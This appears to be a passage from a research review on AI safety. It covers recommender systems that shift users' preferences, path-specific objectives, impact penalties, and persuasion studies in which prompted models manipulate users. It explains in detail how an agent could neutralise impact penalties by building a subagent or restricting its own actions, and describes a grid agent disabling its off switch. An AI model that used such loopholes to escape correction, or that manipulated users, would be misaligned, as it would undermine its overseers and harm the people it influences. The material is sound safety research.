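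The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. A learner that tends to repeat its actions mostly gets 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting, so cooperation can look as good as defection. The learner mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs with myopic Q-learning, and some failures persisted for 50,000 steps. This evidence is weaker than the other results because the cooperation depended on an artificial starting point that included a made-up memory of defecting. Without that starting point, the learner always defected.

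### Why context swapping worked in the tests

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that cooperates then raises the score of the competitor that takes its place, instead of its own.

Swapping brought the unwanted behaviour down to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. But with ten learners and an interval of one step, up to 20% of actions were still cooperative. Swapping also kept Q-learning from settling on cooperation in any run.

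### The recommender simulation

Krueger and colleagues then built a simple model of a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a level of loyalty, which determines how often its members visit, and a set of interests, which determines what they click on. At each step:

1. The simulation draws a user, with loyal types more likely to appear.
2. The recommender predicts which type of article the user will click on and puts an article of that type at the top.
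3. The user clicks on an article.
4. The user type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article.
5. Its interest in that type of article rises by 0.003. The simulation then rescales all its interests so that their squares add up to 1, which lowers the others.

In 20 trials, the researchers compared 20 recommenders trained with and without selection for accuracy every ten steps. Selection made the recommenders learn faster and predict more accurately. It also made the user base and users' interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. The user base typically narrowed to a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

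More accurate recommenders might change their users more even without an incentive to do so, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Those trained with selection caused more change than those trained without it when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. The researchers infer that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive that selection revealed. The result held only when the user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

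Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift when the researchers combined it with selection. The experiment met the method's main condition, since with 20 environments and selection every ten steps, no learner returned to the same environment before the next selection. Krueger and colleagues attribute the failure to the environments becoming less alike, so that the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another.

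Farquhar and colleagues add that rotating learners between environments weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, because each learner returns to the same environments after a full rotation. This matters more in the recommender, where a change in someone's interests can last for hundreds of steps and still be there when the learner returns. In the prisoner's dilemma, the state depends only on the last action, so the next learner gets the whole benefit.

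### Cutting the path in the selection score

Farquhar and colleagues used almost the same simulation to test path-specific objectives, with users' interests as the delicate state. They kept the ten user types, ten article types and 20 environments, but used ten recommendations per step. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, with selection every ten steps, and they repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

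They cut the influence from the score that the outer loop uses to select learners. They computed this score using interests from a baseline instead of users' actual interests, so a recommender gained no advantage in selection from having changed its users. They measured drift by how far the direction of users' interests had moved from the start.

| Training method | Interests used for selection | Drift in interests | Accuracy |
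|---|---|---|---|
| Selection with no cut | Actual interests | More than with any of the three cuts | Similar to the cuts |
| Fixed state | Interests at the start | Reduced | Similar |
| State baseline | Each user's favourite type gains slightly at every step | Reduced | Similar |
| Policy baseline | Simulated interests after random recommendations | Reduced, by marginally more than the other two | Similar |
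| Context swapping | Actual interests | Less at first, more eventually | Slower to improve, then slightly better |

None of these methods appreciably changed how fast loyalty drifted. The designers intended this, having left the recommender free to win loyalty. Each cut added less than 15% to the training time.

Accuracy stayed about the same, so the cuts did not reduce drift simply by making the recommendations worse. Farquhar and colleagues plot the drift over time without stating final values, so their results show its direction more clearly than its size. They also do not measure whether the remaining drift was good or bad.

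### Drift without an incentive

A recommender that chose articles at random also changed users' interests, because the simulation made people more interested in whatever they saw. The recommender learned nothing and had no objective, so no incentive could explain the change.

Under that rule, a useful recommender can cause more drift than a random one. For example, suppose a user has an interest of 0.8 in cats and 0.6 in pandas, the only two topics.

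| Posts shown | Interest in cats | Interest in pandas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 200 posts, alternating between the topics | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 200 posts about cats | 0.94 | 0.35 |

Alternating posts make the two interests more equal, much as random recommendations would on average. A recommender that always serves the stronger interest narrows the user's tastes much more. It would do so even if it scored posts by the user's original interests, because cats score higher than pandas on those too.

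Drift can therefore have two causes. A cut addresses only the drift that occurs because a learner gains by changing its users. Ordinary good recommendations can also cause drift, and to reduce it designers would have to change the recommendations themselves, for instance by requiring more variety, which might make them less accurate.

Language models can also drift through a training loop that doesn't reward influence. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) studies what happens when developers repeatedly train models on text that earlier models generated. The models' political lean could grow stronger, weaken or reverse, depending on the lean of the original human text.

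### Counting side effects as incentives

Carroll and colleagues use a definition of incentive that covers both types of drift. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent acts repeatedly and its actions affect the next state. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds a set of cognitive states $\Theta$ that a person may be in. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the agent's actions can affect which one comes next:

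$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Let $\xi^\theta$ be the sequence of cognitive states over an episode, and let $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ be the policy of doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence the person if every policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal for it satisfies

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi^*) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An instrumental control incentive requires the agent to benefit from the change, but this definition requires only that successful optimization causes a change. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an objective that rewards an agent purely for acting at random. If random actions alter people's preferences, the objective counts as creating an incentive to influence those preferences. A path-specific objective in the recommender simulation also counts if the recommendations that score best under it shift users'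 interests.

Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition partly because Farquhar and colleagues' experiment suggested that real preferences may be unstable. But this definition, like an inaction baseline, requires a meaningful way to do nothing, and a recommender has to show people something. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default in one example, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

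### Longer and shorter horizons

One might hope to prevent influence by limiting how far ahead the agent's objective extends. Carroll and colleagues found that a longer horizon can affect influence in three ways:

- It gives the agent time for types of influence that take many steps.
- It leaves more time for influence to pay off.
- It can reveal costs that appear only later.

The second effect occurs in their example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. With his old views, Bob rates exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates exposure at 100. Suppose the system adds up his ratings as he makes them. Over two steps, constant exposure totals −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving him alone totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

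They prove a more general result for deterministic cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that adds up current ratings has an incentive to cause the change once its horizon is long enough.

Clickbait is an example of the third effect. It gets more clicks today but makes users lose trust in the service, so it is the best choice over a one-step horizon but a bad one over a longer one. Carroll and colleagues say that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a recommender with a longer horizon might also learn to make people addicted.

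There may be no single horizon that separates when influence is worthwhile from when it isn't. In one constructed example, influence first becomes possible with a horizon of two steps, is the best choice from six to 15 steps, and is no longer worthwhile at 16.

### Eight ways to judge changing preferences

If no horizon is safe, designers might instead choose whether to rely on the judgment of the person's past, present or future self. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives on several invented examples, including those of Bob and the clickbait recommender. In another, an AI assistant can push Derek into becoming a poet, which is his dream but would make him unhappy.

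| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Influences Bob? | Pushes Derek? | Shows clickbait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Yes | No | At the last step only |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Yes | Yes | No |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | No | Yes | Yes |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | No | Yes | Yes |
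| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, with a ban on altering how preferences develop | No | No | No |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | No | Yes | Yes |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | No | No | No |

The table assumes that Bob starts with his old views and that the clickbait user starts out trusting the service.

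Carroll and colleagues group Farquhar and colleagues' approach with the natural shifts reward. In the clickbait example, this reward keeps scoring posts by the preferences of a user who never lost trust. Clickbait therefore scores well at every step, and the system ignores the harm clickbait does to the user's trust.

ParetoUD accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. It then rejects any acceptable policy if another acceptable one is better under some of those preferences and no worse under the rest. This allows influence that the person would welcome under all of those preferences, but in Bob's case only doing nothing qualifies. The constrained real-time reward is similarly cautious and can also rule out helpful influence.

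Another of their examples suggests that no general formula will be enough. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now but would approve of it once she had more energy. The ratings and transitions are identical to Bob's, yet many people who object to influencing Bob might approve of nudging Diana. An objective that uses only ratings and transitions has to treat the two cases alike.

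These examples prove that each objective can fail or become too cautious, but they don't show how often this would happen. They also assume that designers already know every set of preferences a person could have and what causes each one.

### Language models over one turn and many

Carroll and colleagues liken the usual way of training language models on human ratings to the final reward. People rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Training could therefore favour persuasive answers even if nobody asked for them. To find out whether such influence builds up, researchers would need to separate the effect of one turn from that of many.

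Two experiments from 2026 come close to this design, but they measure changes in the model. *AMEL* (2026) tests whether a history of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts biases a model's next judgment. It compares histories of 5, 10, 20 and 50 turns with no history, and finds that the bias does not grow with length. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a single question, a continuing conversation, and the same question repeated in fresh conversations to separate drift from random variation. Its continuing conversations covered only 15 questions per model. Researchers can't reset a person's opinions for each condition the way they can reset a model's context.

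The closest comparison in experiments with people is between a conversation and a single message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults either discussed politics with a model, for seven turns on average, or read a 200-word persuasive message. Conversation was 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5, a difference of about three to four percentage points. The extra effect could come from the number of turns or from the model's ability to respond to what each person said. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

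The effect of one conversation may fade further over a longer period. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that an initial shift of 12.9 percentage points had fallen to 1.9 when researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. Influence would accumulate only if later conversations added to it faster than it faded.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested for such accumulation in a field experiment, using a chatbot that the researchers had prompted to work arguments about universal basic income into its conversations. Eight weeks of this had little effect, whereas one open conversation on the subject moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. This suggests that many weeks of exposure do not necessarily have more effect than one conversation. But the two treatments also differed in how openly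 the chatbot argued, and participants in the long experiment may rarely have had a persuasive conversation.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice in conversations of five to ten turns. In the manipulative conditions, the prompt gave the model a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial, and manipulative tactics to use. Participants rated a related belief only before and after the conversation, so the experiment can't show how much each turn changed that belief.

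*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tracked manipulative tactics turn by turn in 13,000 four-turn dialogues. The 13 models tested tended to blur the issue or agree with the user's mistaken views early on, invent facts in the middle, and encourage dependence or apply emotional pressure towards the end. The prompt gave each model a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, so the results are evidence of how models pursue an assigned goal, but not of whether they would develop such a goal in training.

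The users in that experiment were simulated too. Their instructions gave them a 30% to 60% chance of wavering whenever the model targeted a weakness, so the instructions themselves caused part of the effect. Shen and colleagues' results also suggest that counting tactics is a poor way to measure influence. They applied four existing methods of detecting manipulation and persuasion to the conversations in their study, and the scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved.

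Some ways of testing new models leave out influence on users. According to *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), AI companies replay past conversations with a new model to predict how well it will perform. The user's messages stay the same whatever the new model replies. A company that chose models only by this test would not reward any of them for changing users, much as the fixed-state cut did not in the recommender simulation. If it chose them by their results in live conversations, selection could again favour models that had changed users to the models' advantage.

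## Subagents and penalties defined by what one agent can do

Some impact penalties measure changes in the world, such as a shift in a user's preferences. Others, including attainable utility preservation and relative reachability, measure changes in what the agent can do. An agent may be able to get around these two penalties by building a second agent, called a subagent. The subagent becomes powerful while the first agent's own abilities stay the same, so the penalty stays low.

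### Measuring impact by ability

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts with a factory robot whose designers have made a mistake in its reward function. They can correct the function later, but by then the robot may have broken expensive equipment. A broken machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers meant to specify. An agent that stays able to pursue many goals is therefore likely to stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has told it which goal that is.

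Attainable utility preservation puts this into a formula. The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which the agent doesn't have to maximize. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

Here $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could expect under $R_i$ from taking action a and then doing whatever is best for $R_i$. The designers divide the penalty by a scaling term, multiply it by a weight and subtract it from the task reward. Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary functions at random, and five were enough to make an agent in a small grid behave cautiously.

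Relative reachability replaces the auxiliary rewards with states of the world. If reach(x, y) is how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty is the average loss compared with the baseline state $s'_t$:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(\text{reach}(s'_t, s) - \text{reach}(s_t, s),\, 0\big)$$

Suppose a room contains two vases and nothing else matters. There are four possible states, and the agent can reach all of them while both vases are intact. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.75. A penalty based only on whether the agent could restore the original state would be 1 in both cases.

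Krakovna and colleagues tested this difference in a grid where a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take a slightly longer route that leaves the box movable. Either push makes the exact starting state unreachable, so the cruder penalty did not deter the agent from pushing the box into the corner. The relative reachability and attainable utility penalties deterred it with all three baselines.

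The two measures are versions of one formula:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x \, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big), \qquad V_x(s) = \max_{\pi} v_x(s, \pi)$$

The index x runs over states or auxiliary rewards, $w_x$ is a weight, and $v_x(s,\pi)$ is how well policy π does at x from state s. The function f determines which changes count. Relative reachability normally counts only losses. Attainable utility also counts gains, because an agent that avoids shutdown becomes better able to earn almost any reward, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

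The maximum in $V_x$ covers only the policies of the agent that has the penalty. Stuart Armstrong calls such penalties indexical, because they refer to one particular agent.

That maximum can produce odd results even when there is only one agent. In one of Turner and colleagues' grids, the agent is shut down unless it disables an off switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the agent is running, with a discount factor of 0.996. The formula compares disabling the switch immediately, which is worth 250, with idling for one step and then doing whatever best keeps the agent running. That means disabling the switch at the next step, which is worth 249, so the penalty is only 1. A comparison with being shut down, which is worth 0, would give a penalty of 250. The learning agent did disable the switch in this grid because the penalty was so small, and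 inaction rollouts correct the comparison.

### Two buttons and a second robot

Armstrong's argument in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) uses a grid like the one in his example of the robot that blocks its own southward moves. The grid has a blue button for the task reward and a red button that defines the penalty. The red button represents a power that the designers don't want the robot to acquire. Each button gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot stands on it, but the penalty depends only on how well the first robot could earn the red button's reward.

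Each turn of delay again multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ. The first robot starts 8 squares from the red button, so the button is worth $\gamma^8$ to it. If we take γ = 0.9 for illustration, that is 0.43.

The robot can assemble three parts lying next to it into a second robot with the same abilities. Suppose this subagent walks to a square beside the red button. It could press the button on the next turn, so the button's value based on the subagent's abilities is 0.9. But the penalty is based on what the first robot could do. The first robot is still 8 squares away, and if the subagent does not intend to press the button or take orders, the value is still 0.43. If the first robot had walked to the same square itself, the value would have risen to 0.9.

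Armstrong objects that including the subagent's abilities in the penalty, the obvious repair, would require designers to define a subagent in advance. The first robot might instead push a boulder so that it rolls past the red button and onto the blue one. Nobody would ask what the boulder could have done if it had decided to turn, but a fixed program determines a robot's route as firmly as momentum determines the boulder's.

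### An idle agent and the stepwise baseline

If an agent does nothing, the present state and the stepwise inaction baseline are identical, so the penalty is zero no matter what its subagent is doing. The agent therefore only has to avoid a penalty while it builds the subagent.

It can do this in three stages:

1. It assembles the subagent without legs. It is no nearer to the red button while working than it would be while idle, so its ability to reach the button does not change.
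2. It programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then to follow whatever policy the first robot prefers.
3. It attaches the legs. The penalty now assumes that the first robot would head straight for the red button. Because of the two-turn delay, the subagent can neither help nor obstruct it, so the value still doesn't change.

The first robot then stands still for the rest of the episode. The subagent can go anywhere, including onto the red button, and there is never a penalty.

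Rollouts make this harder. If they simulate a policy other than idleness, the first robot can program the subagent to preserve the first robot's ability to reach the red button as long as the first robot follows that policy, and to act without that restriction otherwise. The first robot actually stays idle, so the subagent is soon unrestricted. But if the rollouts simulate idleness, as they usually do, the simulation matches what the first robot really does, so the subagent cannot behave well in the simulation and badly in reality.

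Krakovna replied in the comments on Armstrong's series that rollouts would therefore penalize creating many subagents. The first agent avoids the penalty only if the subagent never earns any of the auxiliary rewards, and designers can choose rewards that make this difficult. They could reward reaching any state other than the one from before the subagent was created. If nothing would have changed without the subagent, this reward is zero in the idle future and positive in a future with an active subagent.

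Armstrong thought this would again require a definition of a subagent. Krakovna disagreed, since the designers need only recognise the starting state. That answer seems right for a static grid, but Armstrong's other objection is harder to dismiss. Creating the subagent must incur a larger penalty than the alternatives, and designers who want a useful agent will set the penalty low enough that the agent can still act. Since the penalty is zero once the subagent exists, building one may still be the way to complete the task with the smallest total penalty. Krakovna agreed that the comparison with other actions matters.

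They also agreed that with idle rollouts, creating a subagent in effect replaces the stepwise baseline with an inaction baseline for the rest of the episode. Krakovna pointed out that this change alone could give an agent a reason to create a subagent. On the winding road described earlier, the stepwise baseline with rollouts can penalize the driver at every turn of the wheel. An inaction baseline does not penalize those actions repeatedly, so an agent could avoid much of the penalty by letting a subagent drive. Krakovna regarded this as a general fault of inaction rollouts, which designers would need to fix even if agents could not create subagents.

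### Gaining power under the inaction baseline

With an ordinary inaction baseline, the penalty no longer disappears when the first robot stands still. In the baseline world it never leaves its starting square, so the red button is always worth $\gamma^8$. Armstrong first considers a penalty that counts only gains:

$$\max\big(0,\; V(s_t) - \gamma^8\big)$$

The robot can avoid this penalty by never coming within 8 squares of the red button. The short route to the blue button passes closer than that, so the robot uses a winding corridor, which takes 28 turns. A subagent can take the short route in 9 turns, so building one is worthwhile if construction takes fewer than 19. If construction takes 5 turns and γ = 0.9, the blue button is worth 0.23 with the subagent and 0.05 through the corridor.

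In this version of the grid, a one-way door near the blue button stops the robot from turning back towards the red one. Without the door, even the end of the long corridor would be too close to the red button, and the robot could not reach the blue button itself without a penalty. Building a subagent would then be strictly better than any other plan that reaches the blue button.

The first robot must give up control of the subagent for this to work. If the subagent would obey a shouted order to go south, having it beside the red button would make the first robot more powerful, and the penalty would apply. The first robot therefore fixes the subagent's programming early and makes it hard to change. The subagent sets off only after it sees that the first robot isn't heading for the red button.

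The penalty still discourages the pair from pressing the red button. If the subagent were going to step onto it, the first robot could get the auxiliary reward just by waiting, so the robot's value for that reward would rise towards 1 as the subagent approached. But the penalty doesn't stop the subagent from becoming able to press the button.

Suppose instead that the red button lies across the short route and gives the auxiliary reward only if a robot stays on it for an odd number of turns. The subagent can cross without earning that reward by pausing on the button for one extra turn. The first robot would be penalized for crossing the same way, because the formula assumes that it would try to earn the auxiliary reward. Every step it takes towards the button therefore counts as a gain in power, even if it plans to make the same pause.

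### Losing power under the inaction baseline

A subagent does not weaken a penalty on losses in the same way. Armstrong moves the red button 15 squares from the start and penalizes only decreases in the first robot's ability to reach it. He also supposes that the subagent needs legs and the first robot has the only pair.

If the first robot gives its legs to an independent subagent, it can no longer reach the red button. Its value drops from $\gamma^{15}$ to 0, and it is penalized on every turn after that. The subagent could go to the red button itself, which would keep the value up for a while. But the button gives its reward only once, so the value drops to 0 as soon as the subagent presses it.

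An obedient subagent avoids the problem. Even without legs, the first robot still counts as able to reach the red button, because it could order the subagent to go there. It then orders the subagent to the blue button. The pair has kept the ability that the penalty was meant to preserve.

Both results follow from comparing three quantities. Let $v(\pi_A, \pi_S)$ be the auxiliary reward if the first agent follows $\pi_A$ and the subagent follows $\pi_S$. Let $\sigma(\pi_A)$ be the subagent's programmed response to the first agent's policy, and $\pi_A^*$ the policy the first agent really follows. Then

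$$v\big(\pi_A^*, \sigma(\pi_A^*)\big) \;\leq\; \max_{\pi_A} v\big(\pi_A, \sigma(\pi_A)\big) \;\leq\; \max_{\pi_A, \pi_S} v(\pi_A, \pi_S)$$

The left quantity is what will actually happen, and the right quantity is what the two agents could achieve if they both tried. The penalty measures the middle quantity. A penalty on gains keeps the middle quantity low, which also limits what actually happens but not what the pair could do. A penalty on losses keeps the middle quantity high, so the pair's joint ability must be at least that high.

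Attainable utility preservation penalizes both gains and losses, so the subagent has to keep the first robot's value steady. In the two-button grid, the subagent might stay within 8 squares of the red button and be ready to go there on command, but always take exactly 8 turns to arrive. Armstrong compares this to someone who has to keep little cash on hand and so spends whatever comes in, but can withdraw more with a bank card at any time.

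### Armstrong's summary

Armstrong collects the results in two tables. The first covers types of penalty:

| Penalty | Does a subagent neutralise it under the stepwise baseline? | Under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Does not refer to a particular agent | Yes | No |
| Refers to one agent's abilities and counts losses | Yes | No |
| Refers to one agent's abilities and counts gains | Yes | Mostly |

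The second applies the inaction baseline to three proposals:

| Proposal | Could the agent build a suitable subagent? | Would this neutralise the penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility preservation | Probably | Mostly |

Armstrong's older "twenty billion questions" proposal penalizes changes in a very long list of facts about the world. The penalty is the same whoever causes a change, so using a subagent makes no difference when the baseline is a world in which the agent did nothing.

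The last row is marked "probably" because a subagent would have to keep the first agent's value steady for every auxiliary reward, and a large set imposes many constraints. Armstrong expects a capable agent to manage this, since he found workable programs himself for the small cases. The subagent also only has to make the penalty lower than it would be for doing the task directly, not eliminate it.

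These results are worse for attainable utility preservation than for relative reachability. In attainable utility preservation, the penalty on gains is meant to keep the agent from escaping correction, and a subagent weakens that penalty. Relative reachability aims to preserve the agent's access to other states, and a subagent leaves that protection in place. The difference comes from the choice of f, not from whether the penalty uses rewards or states. Krakovna and colleagues note that designers can combine either measure with either choice of f, so a version of relative reachability that counted gains would have the same weakness.

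Armstrong worked out these policies by hand rather than training an agent to find them. Turner and colleagues trained agents that could only move in four directions or stay still, so none could have built a subagent. The published experiments therefore don't show how readily a learning system would discover the loophole.

### Lowering a penalty by restricting oneself

Armstrong concludes that the problem doesn't require a second agent. An agent can lower any penalty defined by its possible future actions by ruling some of them out, just as blocking southward moves lowered the penalty. If the robot in the subagent example could stop itself from turning while it walked, it could take the short route past the red button without ever becoming able to press it.

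A subagent is a particularly flexible way of doing this. In Armstrong's most extreme case, the first agent sits in a box inside a powerful subagent, which has promised to obey it in circumstances that both know will never arise. The first agent's measured abilities stay at whatever level gives the lowest penalty, while the subagent is in effect the first agent with fewer restrictions.

One commenter thought the penalty failed because it did not distinguish a subagent from a person. The loophole depends on the comparison with inaction, which lets other agents in the environment act freely. Without that comparison, the agent would have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals. The commenter compared the problem to deciding whether parents are responsible when their child breaks a vase. The answer depends on the child's age and much else, so a reliable impact measure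 might need similarly detailed rules about accountability.

Turner replied that responsibility is a red herring and that the conceptual solution to measuring impact is simple. Armstrong's conclusion supports the claim about responsibility, because rules that made the first agent answerable for its subagent would not stop the first agent from restricting its own movements, which lowers the penalty just as well. But the same conclusion applies to any penalty based on the agent's future options, which makes it harder to accept that the conceptual solution is simple.

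Turner's own remedy was to use the agent's task reward as the only auxiliary reward. The agent would then be penalized for becoming better at its own goal, and a subagent that kept this ability low would defeat the purpose of building it. Armstrong found a way around this too. Suppose the subagent takes N turns to build. The first agent programs it to hold the first agent back for one turn if it is finished on time, and to start work at once if it is finished a turn late. Continuing and pausing for a turn then have the same expected value at every point during construction, so there is no penalty. Once the subagent is finished, the first agent stays idle.

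Turner broadly agreed that self-restriction was the underlying issue, but expected a better design to resolve it, as had happened with earlier objections. Krakovna objected separately to the remedy, because a penalty based only on the agent's own reward cannot prevent side effects that don't affect that reward, such as a broken vase.

### Designs that recognise subagents in advance

Some later proposals deal with subagents directly by assuming that designers can identify the actions that create them. Hudson extends his method for making an agent accept updates so that it also covers any agents it creates, and any that those create in turn. The reward function penalizes any action from a known set that produces an agent without this property. Hudson leaves a full definition of that set to other work, but for the near term he suggests including any action that trains a neural network on a goal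 that resists correction.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to a human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. The impact term adapts attainable utility preservation, but it compares the expected values of chosen features of the world before and after an action rather than measuring how well the agent could do if it tried.

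In Nayebi's model, launching a subagent is a separate action, and every subagent inherits all five objectives. He proves a limit on how often such a system would violate its safety conditions, given small enough errors in learning and planning. That limit is no longer guaranteed if an attacker rewrites a subagent's objectives. Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the conditions, though checking a fixed number of steps is feasible.

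Inheritance is a sensible rule when an AI system starts copies of itself through an interface its developers control. It would not obviously cover Armstrong's robot, which bolts three parts together, or the robot's boulder.

### The same subagent under a path-specific objective

Farquhar and colleagues do not discuss subagents, so this comparison is an inference from their definition. A path-specific objective contains no term for what the agent could do. It calculates the reward with the delicate state Z held at its default values, which are the same whether the agent, a subagent or a boulder actually changes Z. An agent therefore cannot improve its score by getting a subagent to change Z. The objective also has no penalty that the agent could lower by restricting itself.

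Suppose a recommender can launch a helper program that sends messages to users. As in the earlier worked example, the reward is loyalty plus twice the change in tastes. Building the helper lowers the reward by 0.5, and the helper can raise loyalty by 1, shift tastes by 1.2, or do both.

| What the helper changes | Value under the ordinary objective | Value under the path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
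| Tastes only | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| Loyalty only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 2.9 | 0.5 |

With the path-specific objective, the recommender won't build a helper that only changes tastes. This holds only if the designers cut the arrows from the robust state into tastes at every later step, because the helper is part of the robust state. If they cut only the arrows from the recommender's own actions, the helper would again be worth 1.9.

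The result also requires the diagram to include the variable through which the helper acts. Suppose the helper writes to a user's friends, whose opinions make the user click more, but the designers left those opinions out of the diagram. The calculation holds the user's tastes at their default but counts the extra clicks, so the recommender gains by influencing the friends. Forecasting the user's default tastes from what the friends are saying would also reopen the cut path, as forecasting them from loyalty did in the earlier example. Farquhar and colleagues list the choice of variables as an open difficulty because it is often unclear how to divide the real world into nodes.

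A complete diagram still doesn't control what the helper does. In the last row of the table, the recommender builds the helper for its effect on loyalty, but users' tastes still shift by 1.2. The recommender also has no incentive to prefer one objective for the helper over another, except through the effects on loyalty and cost. If the simplest choice is to reward the helper for clicks, the helper will have an ordinary incentive to change users' tastes, even though the recommender has none. An impact penalty on users' tastes, with an inaction baseline, would at least register the change.

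The stability of the delicate state covers only agents with no incentive to change that state, so it doesn't protect against a helper that earns clicks by changing tastes.

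## Other agents that do not share the restriction

A path-specific agent gains nothing by building a helper to change people's tastes, as long as its designers have cut every route into those tastes. But most agents also work alongside systems they did not build. A person may get posts from a path-specific agent, advertisements from another company's system and advice from a chatbot, and the other two systems may have had nothing cut from their objectives. If the agent's actions change how those systems behave, those systems may change the person's tastes in ways that benefit the agent.

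### Two recommenders and one user

In the linear example used earlier, new posts raise loyalty $S_1$ to 1 and shift tastes $Z_2$ by 1.2, and the reward is $S_1 + 2Z_2$. Suppose that a second company's system recommends products on the same site and is more active when users are loyal. Its activity $B_1$ also changes tastes:

$$B_1 = 0.8S_1, \quad Z_2 = Z_1 + 0.4S_1 + 0.3A_1 + 0.5B_1$$

The new posts now raise $B_1$ to 0.8, which moves tastes by another 0.4. The total shift is 1.6, and the reward is 1 + 3.2 = 4.2 instead of 3.4.

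The first company's designers might block only the three paths through which their own recommender influences tastes. They would leave the arrow from $B_1$ to $Z_2$ in place because the second system belongs to someone else.

| What the evaluation removes | $Z_2$ used in the evaluation | Value of the new posts | $Z_2$ in the real world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.6 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| The first recommender's own three routes | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
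| Every change in tastes (Z held at its default) | 0 | 1 | 1.6 |

If only the recommender's own routes are closed, it still gains 0.8 from the change in tastes that the second system causes. If producing the new posts reduced its reward by 1.5, it would still show them, even though the loyalty they earn is worth only 1. It would also give up as much as 0.8 in reward to keep the second system running.

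Farquhar and colleagues' rule removes the arrows into the delicate state from the agent's actions and from the robust state. Their diagram has no other agents. If designers treat the second system's $B_1$ as part of the robust state, the rule removes its arrow into tastes, but the rule doesn't address that arrow if they draw $B_1$ as another agent's decision.

The formula for the objective avoids this ambiguity because it calculates the reward with Z at its default, no matter what would have changed it. If a second system responds to tastes, the formula uses that system's response to the default tastes, so the first recommender can't gain by changing tastes to steer it.

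As in the original example, the real change remains, and tastes still move by 1.6 if the recommender shows the new posts.

The second system may also change tastes when the first recommender shows its usual posts. If $B_1 = 1 + 0.8S_1$, tastes shift by 0.5 under the default, and an accurate forecast of the default includes that shift. The first recommender then caters to the altered tastes and benefits from the change, though it has no incentive to cause it.

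### Cutting the arrow between two agents

Designers could instead cut the route earlier, where one agent's action affects another agent's decision. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested this in two small games where one agent can deceive another.

In the first game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats. A second agent, the target, sees this action and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for the action that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak).

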